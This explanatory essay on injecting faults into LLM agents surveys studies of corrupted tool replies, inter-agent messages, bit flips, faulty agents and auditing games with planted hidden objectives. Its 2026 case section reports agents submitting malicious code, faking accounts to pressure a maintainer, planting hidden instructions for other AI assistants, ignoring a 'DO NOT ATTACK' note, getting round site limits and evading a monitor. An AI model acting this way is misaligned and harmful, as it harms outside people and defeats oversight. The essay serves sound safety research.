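MapCoder lost more than twice as much as any other system in most of these tests. According to *AgentChaos*, the description published with the software, a single early fault lowered MapCoder's success rate by up to 83.87%. MapCoder is a pipeline in which each agent builds on the previous one's output, so a bad plan leads to bad code. Agents in a conversation or debate have more chances to notice that something is missing.

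In AgentChaos's figures, the ranking of the systems depends on the model, although the paper claims it is identical for all four. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with the other three models. Only MapCoder kept the same rank with every model, which was last. The ranking also depends on the type of task. With Claude, AutoGen lost more than EvoMAC on HumanEval but about half as much on mathematics and general knowledge.

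The fifth system, Mini-SE, is a single agent with four tools, and it lost only 0.87 points. But it ran on SWE-bench Pro, a different and much harder benchmark, where it may have solved so few tasks without faults that its score had little room to fall. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether one agent is safer than five.

### Why cut-off replies do the most harm

Truncation, which cuts a reply short, did more harm than any other kind of fault. Suppose a planning agent writes ten steps for a program, but the coding agent receives only the first three. Those steps are clear and correctly formatted, so the coding agent writes a program that carries them out. The next agent tests the program against the same three steps, and no agent detects that the other seven are missing.

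If the coding agent had received a server error instead, the system would probably have asked for the plan again and got all ten steps. A more serious fault can therefore do less damage if it is brief and the system responds to it. The system loses this protection when the fault affects every call. In those cases, the project's developers found the largest losses from any single kind of fault, up to 62.39 points.

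The experiment in *AgentChaos* may exaggerate the harm from ordinary errors. In one sample record, the words "HTTP 500: Internal Server Error" arrive as the text of an otherwise successful reply. Code that retries automatically after a real server error wouldn't recognise this one, so the agent has to notice the problem by reading the reply.

Garbled text lowered scores by less than 7 points, although the package description calls faults in a reply's value "the most dangerous in practice" because they resemble valid output. A garbled reply is usually easy to recognise, and a language model can often still work out what it meant. AgentChaos tests few of the more deceptive wrong values, such as a valid but incorrect date.

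Diagnosis after a failure was also poor. Given the record of a failed run, the methods the developers tried identified the kind of fault less than 53% of the time and the step where it occurred less than 56% of the time. They identified truncation correctly in only 4.3% of cases. According to the project page, developers tend to blame the model's ability instead. This is understandable, since a program that omits seven of ten steps looks like the work of a weak model.

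*When Agentic Executions Fail* also reports that language models diagnosed injected faults with low accuracy. For some faults, they did better when they could compare the record of the faulty run with that of a fault-free run on the same input. The fault-free run acted as a control that helped with diagnosis, whereas the control group in a ChAP experiment only showed whether a fault did harm. An engineer investigating a real outage might not have a fault-free record, but could often rerun the same task afterwards.

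The losses in the table shouldn't be read as predictions. AgentChaos averages results across all its set-ups, regardless of how often each fault happens in practice, and the developers excluded tasks in which the fault never triggered. They also rebuilt every agent system on a single toolkit, according to the project's code repository, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*. This makes the systems easier to compare, but the originals may handle errors differently.

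### When messages between agents fail

Zhou and colleagues studied faults in messages between agents across more than 29,000 runs. They used 100 tasks, including web shopping, website administration, software repair and office work. Three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) each did the tasks in three arrangements of agents.

In the main experiment, a fault could affect either of two messages. One was the request that tells a worker agent what to do, which sometimes never arrived. The other was the evidence that the worker hands on when it has finished. This could go missing, arrive too late, lose part of its content, contain altered information, or be an old message sent again. With a fault-free control, that makes seven conditions:

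100 tasks × 7 conditions × 3 models × 3 arrangements × 3 repetitions = 18,900 runs

In the main experiment, the fault reached the intended message in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed. Further runs varied the fault's position and tested protections.

Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The overall figure depends on how often the researchers injected each fault, so the separate figures are more informative:

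| Fault | Share of resulting failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence arrives with part missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence arrives with altered information | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives again | 10.0% |
| The request never arrives | 2.3% |
| Evidence never arrives, or misses its deadline | 0% |

A standard chaos engineering tool would have trouble producing the silent failures. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues injected network faults in 3,600 runs and detected no problem for the agents in 36% of them. Corrupted packets never reached an agent as an altered message, because networks discard and resend damaged data. A message with missing evidence is more likely to come from the software that assembles, stores or shortens messages, so engineers need to inject the fault there.

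Some of the silent failures were less serious than they sound. In one example, the agents were answering a question about Reddit posts. The message to the checking agent had lost three required pieces of evidence, but the checker accepted it and the final answer was correct. Zhou and colleagues counted this as a failure because their rules required evidence as well as an answer. That rule is reasonable for work that somebody will audit, but it makes the failure rates higher than the share of wrong answers.

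### The value of a second route

The three arrangements differ in how the worker's evidence reaches the agent that makes the final decision.

| Arrangement | Route of the evidence | Success with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Through a checker | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | To a supervisor, which checks it and decides | 3.2% |
| Flat | Through a checker and also directly | 53.0% |

Flat's high success rate depends heavily on where the researchers put the faults. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the evidence on its way from the worker, and Flat sends a second copy from a point before the fault. Flat succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the other two arrangements when the evidence failed to arrive. But the three were within half a point of one another when the request to the worker was lost, because a worker that never receives a request has no evidence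 to send by any route.

The agents could also recover information by fetching it again. In the website administration tasks, the worker looks at one page after another. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 DeepSeek runs in which one of these observations went missing, all in the two arrangements without a second route. In 82 of them the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. When the fault affected the final evidence instead, no worker looked again and every run failed.

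The effect of a fault also depended on the kind of task. In Flat, altered evidence caused 99.6% of the shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1% of the software repairs. When parts of the evidence were missing, 53.0% of the shopping tasks and 100% of the software repairs failed. A company therefore can't assume that a fault that did little harm to one agent's work will do little harm to another's.

The second route barely reduced silent failures. In runs with complete records, 94.6% failed with Sequential and 32.1% with Flat, but the share that failed silently only fell from 17.6% to 16.6%. About half of the remaining failures in Flat were silent. The deciding agent has an obvious reason to rely on the other copy when evidence is missing, but if two plausible copies disagree, it has to work out which one is right.

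Changing the arrangement to Flat rescued far more failed runs than changing the model did, and the two changes rescued almost entirely different runs. The choice of model mattered more once Flat had delivered the evidence. Of the tasks that succeeded without a fault, faults caused 36.8% to 61.6% to fail in Flat, depending on the model, compared with about 97% for every model in the other arrangements.

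Delays between agents have received less study. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, present llmmas-otel, a tool that records each step of a group of agents and can inject faults into their messages, tool calls and model calls. They tried it on ChatDev, in which agents design, write and test software by talking to each other. Delaying one message by a second made a run 59 seconds longer on average, and delaying one model reply made it 48 seconds longer.

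Seyedghorban and colleagues think the delay cascades through later steps, but ordinary variation may explain much of the result, because a delay doesn't change the text agents read. The median increases were only 7 and 14 seconds, which suggests that a few very long runs raised the averages. Comparing two fault-free groups would help show how much of the result is ordinary variation.

### Loud and silent faults

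Other experiments support the finding that agents notice obvious faults more easily than subtle ones. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent set-ups on twelve tool faults, ten times each. They passed 184 of 200 tests when the tool failed to run properly, but only 95 of 200 when it ran and returned poor data. Kraishan's agents, described earlier, likewise recognised explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values.

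An early experiment with a forerunner of MCP-Injector distinguishes between obvious and subtle wrong values. Iannillo (2025), in *ChaosLLM*, gave three OpenAI models five simple questions, such as how to convert 150 euros to dollars at a rate of 1.1. The tool injected five kinds of fault, with 45 runs for each.

| Fault in the tool | Correct answers out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Slow reply | 45 |
| Obviously garbled result | 37 |
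| Tool unreachable | 31 |
| Slightly wrong result | 20 |
| No reply at all | 15 |

When a tool returned an obviously garbled result, the agents usually ignored it and worked out the answer themselves. When the result was only slightly wrong, they gave a wrong answer without warning in 24 of the 45 runs (the paper's text gives 26, but its table adds up to 24). A tool that never replied led to the fewest correct answers, but most of those failures were timeouts, which are easy to detect. The models could answer these simple questions without tools, so agents with harder tasks would probably recover less often.

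A clear error signal helps an agent finish its task only if the agent can act on it. Most of MCP-Injector's faults were explicit errors, yet scores collapsed because the errors never stopped and the agents had no other source of data. Zhou and colleagues' agents always got a signal when the final evidence went missing, but those with only one route almost always failed. In the AgentChaos experiments, plain errors did less harm than truncation, partly because a second request could succeed. Even when the agent can't finish, the signal has some value because the agent can report the failure, or an engineer can step in before anyone relies on the result.

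### Does structure matter more than the model?

Three of the research teams argue that structure matters more than the choice of model, but they mean different things by structure. Zhou and colleagues mean a second route for the same evidence. The AgentChaos team means whether agents work in a pipeline or keep revising their work. *MAS-FIRE* (2026), another study that injected faults into groups of agents, also favours revision. It found that designs in which agents loop back to earlier steps neutralised more than 40% of the faults that caused a complete collapse in straight-line designs.

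Iannillo and colleagues mean the framework, and their evidence is the weakest. Scores fell by about 4.3 points in LangChain and by almost a point more in each of the other two frameworks. Before correcting for multiple comparisons, one of these differences was barely statistically significant and the other was not significant. The MCP-Bench agent also called more tools and so received nearly four times as many faults per run as LangChain, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the framework's error handling from the effect of receiving more faults.

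The evidence that the choice of model matters little also has gaps. The four models in the AgentChaos experiments were all fairly strong, so their similar losses don't show that a weak model would have done as well. *MAS-FIRE* found only that stronger models do not improve robustness in every case. In *AgentCheck*, the choice of model made a clear difference when a tool returned poor data. A DeepSeek agent passed 29 of its 40 tests of this kind, while a Llama agent passed 13.

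These results are compatible if the benefit of a better model depends on what information reaches it. A better model does little for a pipeline that has lost its only copy of the evidence, or for an agent whose tools all return errors. It is more likely to help when the information arrives but looks suspicious, for example when a converted price is ten times too high. Iannillo found a similar limit in ChaosLLM. When a tool never replied, the strongest model, o3, answered correctly in 9 of 15 runs, and the other two models in 3 each. In all of those correct runs, the agent solved the problem without calling the blocked tool. All three models failed every time on the one question that required them to get today's date from a tool.

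## Can wrong behaviour itself be injected?

Faults injected into tools and messages leave an agent's own judgement intact. To test how a system copes when the model itself reasons badly or chooses the wrong action, engineers need mistakes on demand, but natural mistakes are unpredictable. Researchers have instead damaged the numbers inside a model, made one agent in a group produce errors, or trained a flaw into a model to see who finds it.

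### Flipping bits in a model

Computers store each of a model's weights as a row of bits. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, one bit gives the sign, eight set the scale and seven hold the digits. Flipping the last digit bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, while flipping the top scale bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Radiation and low voltage occasionally flip bits in chips. Engineers call this a soft error because it corrupts data without damaging the chip.

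Researchers were injecting soft errors into neural networks before language models became common. TensorFI, one of the earlier tools, changes values inside networks built with Google's TensorFlow software. Much of this work used image classifiers, which give one label per picture, so a fault either changes the label or doesn't. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so an error in one piece can cause errors in all the later ones.

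Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, injected more than 13 million faults into language models, most of which had about 7 or 8 billion parameters. To imitate a computing error, they flipped one or two bits in an activation, an intermediate value that the model calculates. To imitate a memory error, they flipped two bits in a weight, since modern chips can correct a single flipped bit in memory. They flipped the weight's bits back after each run, so they could switch this fault on and off much as ChAP did with calls to the bookmarks service.

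Performance fell by only 2.28% on average. The largest drop, 13.09%, came from memory errors in a Qwen model solving school maths problems. An error in a weight affects every step of an answer and soon spreads through the whole calculation, while an error in an activation affects one step, and the model's regular rescaling of its values often removes it.

For the maths problems, Sun and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers into distorted text, such as endless repetition, and readable text that was subtly wrong. Computing errors distorted about 1% of outputs, and memory errors distorted 13.28%. Subtly wrong answers outnumbered distorted ones except when the Qwen model had memory errors. In one example, a plus sign became a minus sign in the second step, and the mistake carried through to the final answer.

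The faults probably didn't cause all of these fluent mistakes. Sun and colleagues counted any answer that differed from the answer key, so the subtly wrong group seems to include mistakes that the models would have made anyway. Some of these mistakes followed flips in the lowest bits, which barely change a number.

The effect also depends on how many bits are flipped. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied the share of flipped bits from one in a trillion to one in 10,000. At low rates, the corrupted answers were mostly coherent text with faulty reasoning. As the rate rose, models solving maths problems began to mix languages or stop early, and finally produced garbled text. In programming tasks the change was abrupt, and above one flip in a billion bits every corrupted answer was garbled. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has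 about 112 flipped bits at that rate. At one in a trillion it usually has none, so much of the bad reasoning at the lowest rates may again come from the model itself rather than the flipped bits.

Both experiments changed only the model's weights and activations. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into the instructions the graphics chip runs, where a flipped bit can also corrupt a memory address. One flip led to a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. As the number of flips grew, crashes came to make up most of these failures. Flipping one of the lower bits of a stored value caused about 17% of runs to crash, while fewer than 1% finished with different text. Operators can easily detect a crash, so experiments that alter only weights and activations make hardware errors look harder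 to detect than they are.

Flipped bits can reproduce the symptoms of some natural faults. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) saw a DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese, much as a wrong setting at Anthropic had put Chinese characters into English answers. They also found that faults in a model's last three or four layers did the most harm, because later layers can partly correct an earlier error. But Chai and colleagues found that the first layer of one Llama model was the most fragile.

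An engineer who flips a bit can choose which bit to flip, but not which mistake the system then makes. Flipping bits is therefore a reasonable way to test an alarm that should notice bad answers of any kind, but a poor way to find out what happens when an agent makes a specific mistake, such as booking the 21st instead of the 12th.

### A faulty agent in a group

Engineers have more control if they make one member of a group of agents produce the errors. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used two methods to do this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. The first used a language model to rewrite an agent's instructions so that it would do its usual job but slip in errors that other agents might miss. The second intercepted the agent's messages and used a model to replace a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones.

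Rewriting the instructions is simple but unreliable. Agents running on GPT-3.5 tended to go back to working correctly when the other agents asked for corrections. Intercepting messages gives exact control over the number and kind of errors.

The researchers tested six systems, two for each structure, on programming, maths, translation and judging texts. Only one agent was faulty at a time.

| Structure | Communication | Average drop in score, out of 100 |
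|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Some agents exchange messages as equals, with another above them | 5.5 |
| Flat | All agents exchange messages in both directions | 10.5 |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 |

The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, but still ranks them best.

Performance fell most in programming, by an average of 22.6 points, and least in translation, by 4.7. Errors of meaning, such as a loop that starts at the wrong number, did more harm than broken syntax. In three systems, adding more errors to each message eventually improved the results, because the other agents noticed and asked for corrections. Some systems did better with an injected error than without one. In one case, an agent spotted the injected error, and the correction also removed a mistake already in the code. But all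 six systems could accept faulty code if a comment beside it claimed the bug was fixed.

Huang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues use the same names for different designs, so this ranking only seems to contradict Zhou's experiments on message faults, in which the flat arrangement did far better than the hierarchical one. In the hierarchical systems that Huang and colleagues tested, several agents work on the same problem, and the agent above them sees more than one answer. In Zhou's hierarchical system, the supervisor depends on a single worker, and only the flat arrangement has a second route for the evidence.

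In both studies, the agent that made the decision did best with a second source, but which kind of source helps depends on the fault. A second copy of a message helps if the first gets lost. If the worker made a mistake, both copies contain it, and only another agent that has worked on the problem separately is likely to help.

The experiment with faulty agents can't show how much the structure itself contributed, because it included only two systems of each type and the faulty agent's job differed between them. That agent wrote the code in the linear systems, but in one of the hierarchical systems it was one of two debaters in front of a judge.

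Huang and colleagues also told every agent to challenge what it received and added an inspector to correct messages. Together, these recovered up to 96.4% of the loss in one linear system. The figure probably overstates how well they would work against natural mistakes, because all the agents ran on the same model and the inspector would likely make the same ones.

### Byzantine faults

A component with a Byzantine fault can do anything, including sending different answers to different partners. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while a second lieutenant claims the commander said "retreat". Either the commander or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. Without signatures that nobody can forge, a group can guarantee agreement only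 if fewer than a third of its members are faulty, so a group of seven can tolerate two faulty members.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of language models often exceed this limit. They connected seven agents in various patterns, made as many as six of them "malicious" and let them exchange answers. With six malicious agents, the group still got seven to nine of ten maths questions right. On ten questions about the safety of requests, it got between one and nine right, depending on which agents could communicate with each other. The worst result came from a star pattern with a malicious agent at the centre, through which every message had to pass.

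The bad agents were weaker models, for example GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini, rather than Byzantine agents in the usual sense. The researchers picked questions that weaker models tend to get wrong, yet 63% to 71% of the seven agents' maths answers were right before any discussion. One strong agent supplies only a seventh of the answers, so the weak ones must have been right more than half the time. The classical limit is about what a group can guarantee against the worst possible behaviour, so a good average against ordinary mistakes doesn't break it.

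In a harder version, only one answer in seven was right at the start, and the group still chose correctly on all ten questions of each kind. It gave more weight to the answers scored highest by a classifier, which estimates from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. When the agents stated their own confidence instead, the group got only two to four of the ten safety questions right. The classifier works only if every agent reports its internal activity truthfully, and a Byzantine agent might not.

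*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) treats faulty agents and adversarial agents as separate groups, which avoids some of this confusion. The weaker models may be the more useful test of everyday reliability, because their mistakes occur naturally.

### Models with a known flaw

Developers examine models for harmful tendencies before release, and they can test the examiners too. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know the right answer, as in airport screening tests that add fictional weapons to X-ray images.

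Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with four teams. It had trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting weaknesses in how training rewarded its answers. Three teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who know the answer can't play again, a problem *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes.

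Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught the behaviour with either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. Covering every combination produced 56 models.

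The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a second model that writes many pieces of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a second model that sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
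| Chat, and changes to the target's internal activity that push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

The push towards honesty backfired because the models often confessed to faults that they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

The agent's success depended heavily on the behaviour. With chat alone, it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it found opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one model. With either of two other tools, it found that opposition in 15 of 16 runs on that model.

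Access to a model's internals helped less than the 2025 game might suggest. Tools that read or change internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate. On models given the more effective training not to confess, the same tools lowered the success rate by more than three percentage points.

Chaos engineers check that an injected fault actually occurred. Planted flaws need the same check, because an investigator may search well and still miss a flaw that seldom appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set two conditions in advance for 13 of the AuditBench models. Each model had to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations designed to trigger it, and had to show it more often than the unaltered Qwen3-14B model by clearly more than 20 percentage points. Only seven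 of the 13 met both conditions.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that researchers plant flaws because they often don't know the truth about natural ones. But a test can mislead if the planted flaws are much easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Some injected flaws are probably easier to detect than flaws that arise from ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow subjects, for example to believe a false fact or to give bad medical advice. Comparing a model's internal activity before and after this training can reveal what the training was about. A flaw that arose from ordinary training might leave no such trace.

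Other planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, whereas a model that simply flatters people would not have been. The success rate for finding planted flaws is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate for natural ones.

The training method alone makes a large difference to how often tools succeed. For the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a similar finding about studies of models' internals, and proposes checking that a model with a planted flaw still has natural-looking internal activity and reasoning. Until researchers know which method produces flaws most like natural ones, a tool that works on all four groups of AuditBench models is a safer choice than one that does very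 well on only one.

The objection is weaker for bit flips, since they do occur in real chips. The tianpan.co blog post *silent data corruption meets stochastic software* (2026) attributes fewer than 40% of real events to a single flipped bit, which is weak evidence that real hardware defects are messier than the faults most experiments inject. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) classified 102 software bugs that made models produce unexpected output. The output was garbled in 36% of cases and meaningless in 20%, a much larger share of obvious nonsense than Sun and colleagues usually saw. But users are more likely to report nonsense than a plausible wrong sum.

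The faulty agents were probably the least natural. In the default setting, Huang and colleagues put errors into a fifth of every message the agent sent, and a competent agent seldom makes that many.

### Starting from the losses

An agent can go wrong in endless ways, so engineers need some method of deciding which wrong behaviour to inject. In Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a talk at an MIT workshop, Yury Niño proposes working backwards from harm. The proposal borrows from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of finding hazards that Nancy Leveson, co-author of the 1986 experiment on separately written programs, helped to develop. It has four steps:

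1. List the losses that would be unacceptable and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of what controls what, and what information comes back.
3. Look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would create a hazard, for example because they are unauthorised or come too late.
4. Turn each critical one into a hypothesis and test it outside production.

Niño applies this to a bank's conversational assistant.

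| Loss | Test | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A customer says they will buy a $2,000 laptop if they save $500 this month | The assistant makes no payment |
| Service | Calls to the bank's systems take five seconds longer while many customers use the assistant | The service stays available, and the assistant's records agree with the bank's |
| Privacy | A message contains hidden instructions to reveal recent queries | The assistant ignores or removes them, or returns an error |

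The talk reports no measurements, so we don't yet know whether this finds more weaknesses than choosing faults at random. Its example with slow calls also shows how easily a test can miss the worst outcome. Niño defines failure as a customer seeing a timeout while the bank doesn't process the payment. It would be worse if the payment went through despite the timeout, because the customer might then pay again.

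The laptop test waits for the model to make a mistake rather than injecting a fault, so a mistake that happens once in 1,000 conversations could take thousands of runs to study. Engineers could inject the unsafe action instead, by replacing the model's reply with an order to pay $2,000 and checking whether anything blocks the payment. Every run would then test the protection, but engineers would still need ordinary evaluation to learn how often the model gives such an order by itself.

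For some protections, it doesn't matter whether the injected mistake looks natural. A fixed rule that asks the customer to confirm any payment over $500 works the same way whether the order to pay came from the model or from an engineer. But a second model that reads the whole conversation before approving a payment may respond differently, because an order that appears out of nowhere is easier to catch than one that follows several steps of plausible but mistaken reasoning.

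## Can such experiments be run on live AI systems?

Engineers can inject faults into a live agent much as Netflix did with its services, but they can't limit the harm as easily. When ChAP stopped an experiment, viewers could press play again and watch their film. An agent may have sent an email, bought something or filed a false report before engineers stop the experiment, and stopping it doesn't undo those actions. The blast radius therefore depends on what the agent can do as well as on how many customers take part.

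### A timeout after the booking

Take a travel company whose agent books flights at $300 each. Its engineers want to know what happens when a confirmation gets lost, so they inject that fault into 1% of bookings:

1. The agent asks the airline's system for a seat.
2. The airline makes the booking and charges the customer's card.
3. The fault injector holds back the confirmation until the agent's timeout expires.
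4. The agent has no way of knowing from the timeout whether the booking went through, so it tries again.
5. The airline makes a second booking, and the customer has now paid $600.

The experiment tests whether the agent looks up the customer's reservations before trying again, as a careful agent would. If the company handles 2,000 bookings an hour, the fault affects 20 of them. If a quarter of those lead to a second booking, customers have five unwanted tickets after an hour. Ending the experiment protects later customers, but somebody still has to cancel those five tickets, and the airline may refuse a refund. If a duplicate took the last seat on a flight, it also harmed a passenger outside the experiment.

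An automatic stop might not help, because completed bookings are a natural measure of steady state for a travel company and every duplicate raises the count. With 25 bookings for 20 customers, the experimental group would look healthier than the control group. Engineers would have to count bookings per customer to notice the problem.

The engineers could avoid the harm by injecting the fault earlier. ChAP's code returned an error instead of making the call, and if they did the same here, the airline would never receive the first request. Booking again would then be the right response, so the experiment would be safe but couldn't reveal the weakness.

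Agents can also find workarounds that nobody planned. When an ordinary program can't reach the booking service, it runs whatever fallback its programmers wrote. An agent with a web browser and an email account might instead buy the ticket from another seller or write to the airline, so limits on the booking tool may not contain the agent's actions.

### Two cases from 2026

Two sets of incidents show how far agents can go beyond their task. Both are evidence about containment, though neither was a chaos experiment, since nobody injected a fault to see what would happen.

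In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking skills of seven models on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as it usually did. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

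In October, AISI published a fuller investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

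The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI didn't discover them until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within about an hour, but the agents had already had up to three days to act. The fake accounts and messages remained after the runs ended, so AISI had to work with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

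The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent deliberately leaked its own login details for this purpose. In a fault experiment, such contact between runs could spread the fault's effects from the experimental group to the control group. It would also undermine any calculation that treats the runs as independent.

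AISI made mistakes in setting up the test, and in some runs the instructions wrongly implied that no solution existed within the rules. This makes the case more relevant to chaos engineering, because an engineer who injects a permanent fault also blocks the normal route to a goal, but does so on purpose to see what the agent tries instead. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, though some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

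Anthropic reported less serious cases on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of action by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get round limits in the tool that fetches web pages

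Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

An instruction is the easiest limit to set, but the agent may not follow it. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the July run from a recorded point, with simulated tools and an edited summary of the agent's earlier work. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%. A direct instruction from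 the developer or user might work better than a line in a summary, but a company that gives an agent a credit card shouldn't rely on either.

Asking a model what it would do isn't a reliable safeguard either. Six of the seven models in this experiment often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people.

AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Software has to block irreversible actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. If it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. ChAP could wait for a difference between two groups of viewers because a few failed video starts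 did little harm, but a company can't let an agent send several forged reports before stopping it.

Such monitors can miss things. In a separate Anthropic incident, Mythos 5's reasoning contained an invalid but reassuring justification for its actions, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged them. A fixed list of permitted websites doesn't depend on how convincing the reasoning is, but it fails if a permitted site gives access to blocked ones. If the list includes a link-shortening service, for instance, the agent may be able to reach everything else through it.

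### Simulated, replayed, shadow and live experiments

Engineers can reduce the risk by simulating some or all of the agent's environment, but each method leaves out a different part of the live system.

| Method | What happens when the agent acts | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | Software or another language model makes up a reply | Details of the real tools, and sometimes the appearance of reality |
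| Replayed traffic | The agent receives replies recorded in an earlier run | Replies to anything the agent did not do in that run |
| Shadow run | The agent reads live data, but software withholds its purchases, messages and other changes | The consequences of its own actions |
| Limited live trial | Real tools carry out the action if it falls within set limits | Behaviour that needs more money or wider permissions |

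**Simulated tools** are the safest choice if the simulation is cut off from real systems. In September 2026, Anthropic described incidents in which models had been told they were in a simulation but were mistakenly connected to the real internet. A simulation also includes only what its builders thought of. If the simulated airline always shows a new booking immediately, an agent that checks before retrying will never book twice. A real airline might take a minute to update its records, so the agent could check, find nothing and book again.

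Replayed traffic keeps the real replies and their delays, but it works badly for fault experiments because the fault is supposed to change what the agent does. For example, a recorded run might go from search to booking to confirmation. If engineers replace the confirmation with a timeout and the agent asks for a list of reservations, the recording contains no reply to that request. AISI's method combined the two approaches by starting from a real recorded run and using a simulator to generate replies consistent with the information in it.

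In a shadow run, the agent works on copies of real customers' requests while the company's normal system serves the customers. The agent faces the variety of live traffic, but the software withholds its actions, so nobody receives a wrong ticket. Suppose the agent tries to book a flight and receives a made-up timeout. It checks the airline's live records and finds no booking, because the software never sent the request. The agent is then right to book again, but an engineer who assumes that the first booking went through will count a duplicate. To avoid this, the software has to record every withheld action and add its effects to what the agent reads later, so part of the shadow run becomes a simulation. Reading can also have side effects, since a search can use up a paid quota or temporarily hold a seat.

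A small live trial avoids these problems, and a spending limit caps the financial harm. Suppose each customer's limit covers one unwanted ticket, and engineers want to detect a rise in double bookings from 2% to 25%. They need about 30 runs per group by the usual formula, so unwanted tickets in the experimental group can cost at most $9,000. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 runs per group. The expected cost is still about $14,000, but the limit guarantees only that the total will stay below about $7 million.

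A tighter limit would block the second ticket. The engineers could still count the agent's attempts to buy it, but the refused payment would be a second fault, so the agent's next step would no longer show how it handles a lost confirmation alone. The limits also have to cover harmful actions that cost no money, such as emailing the wrong person.

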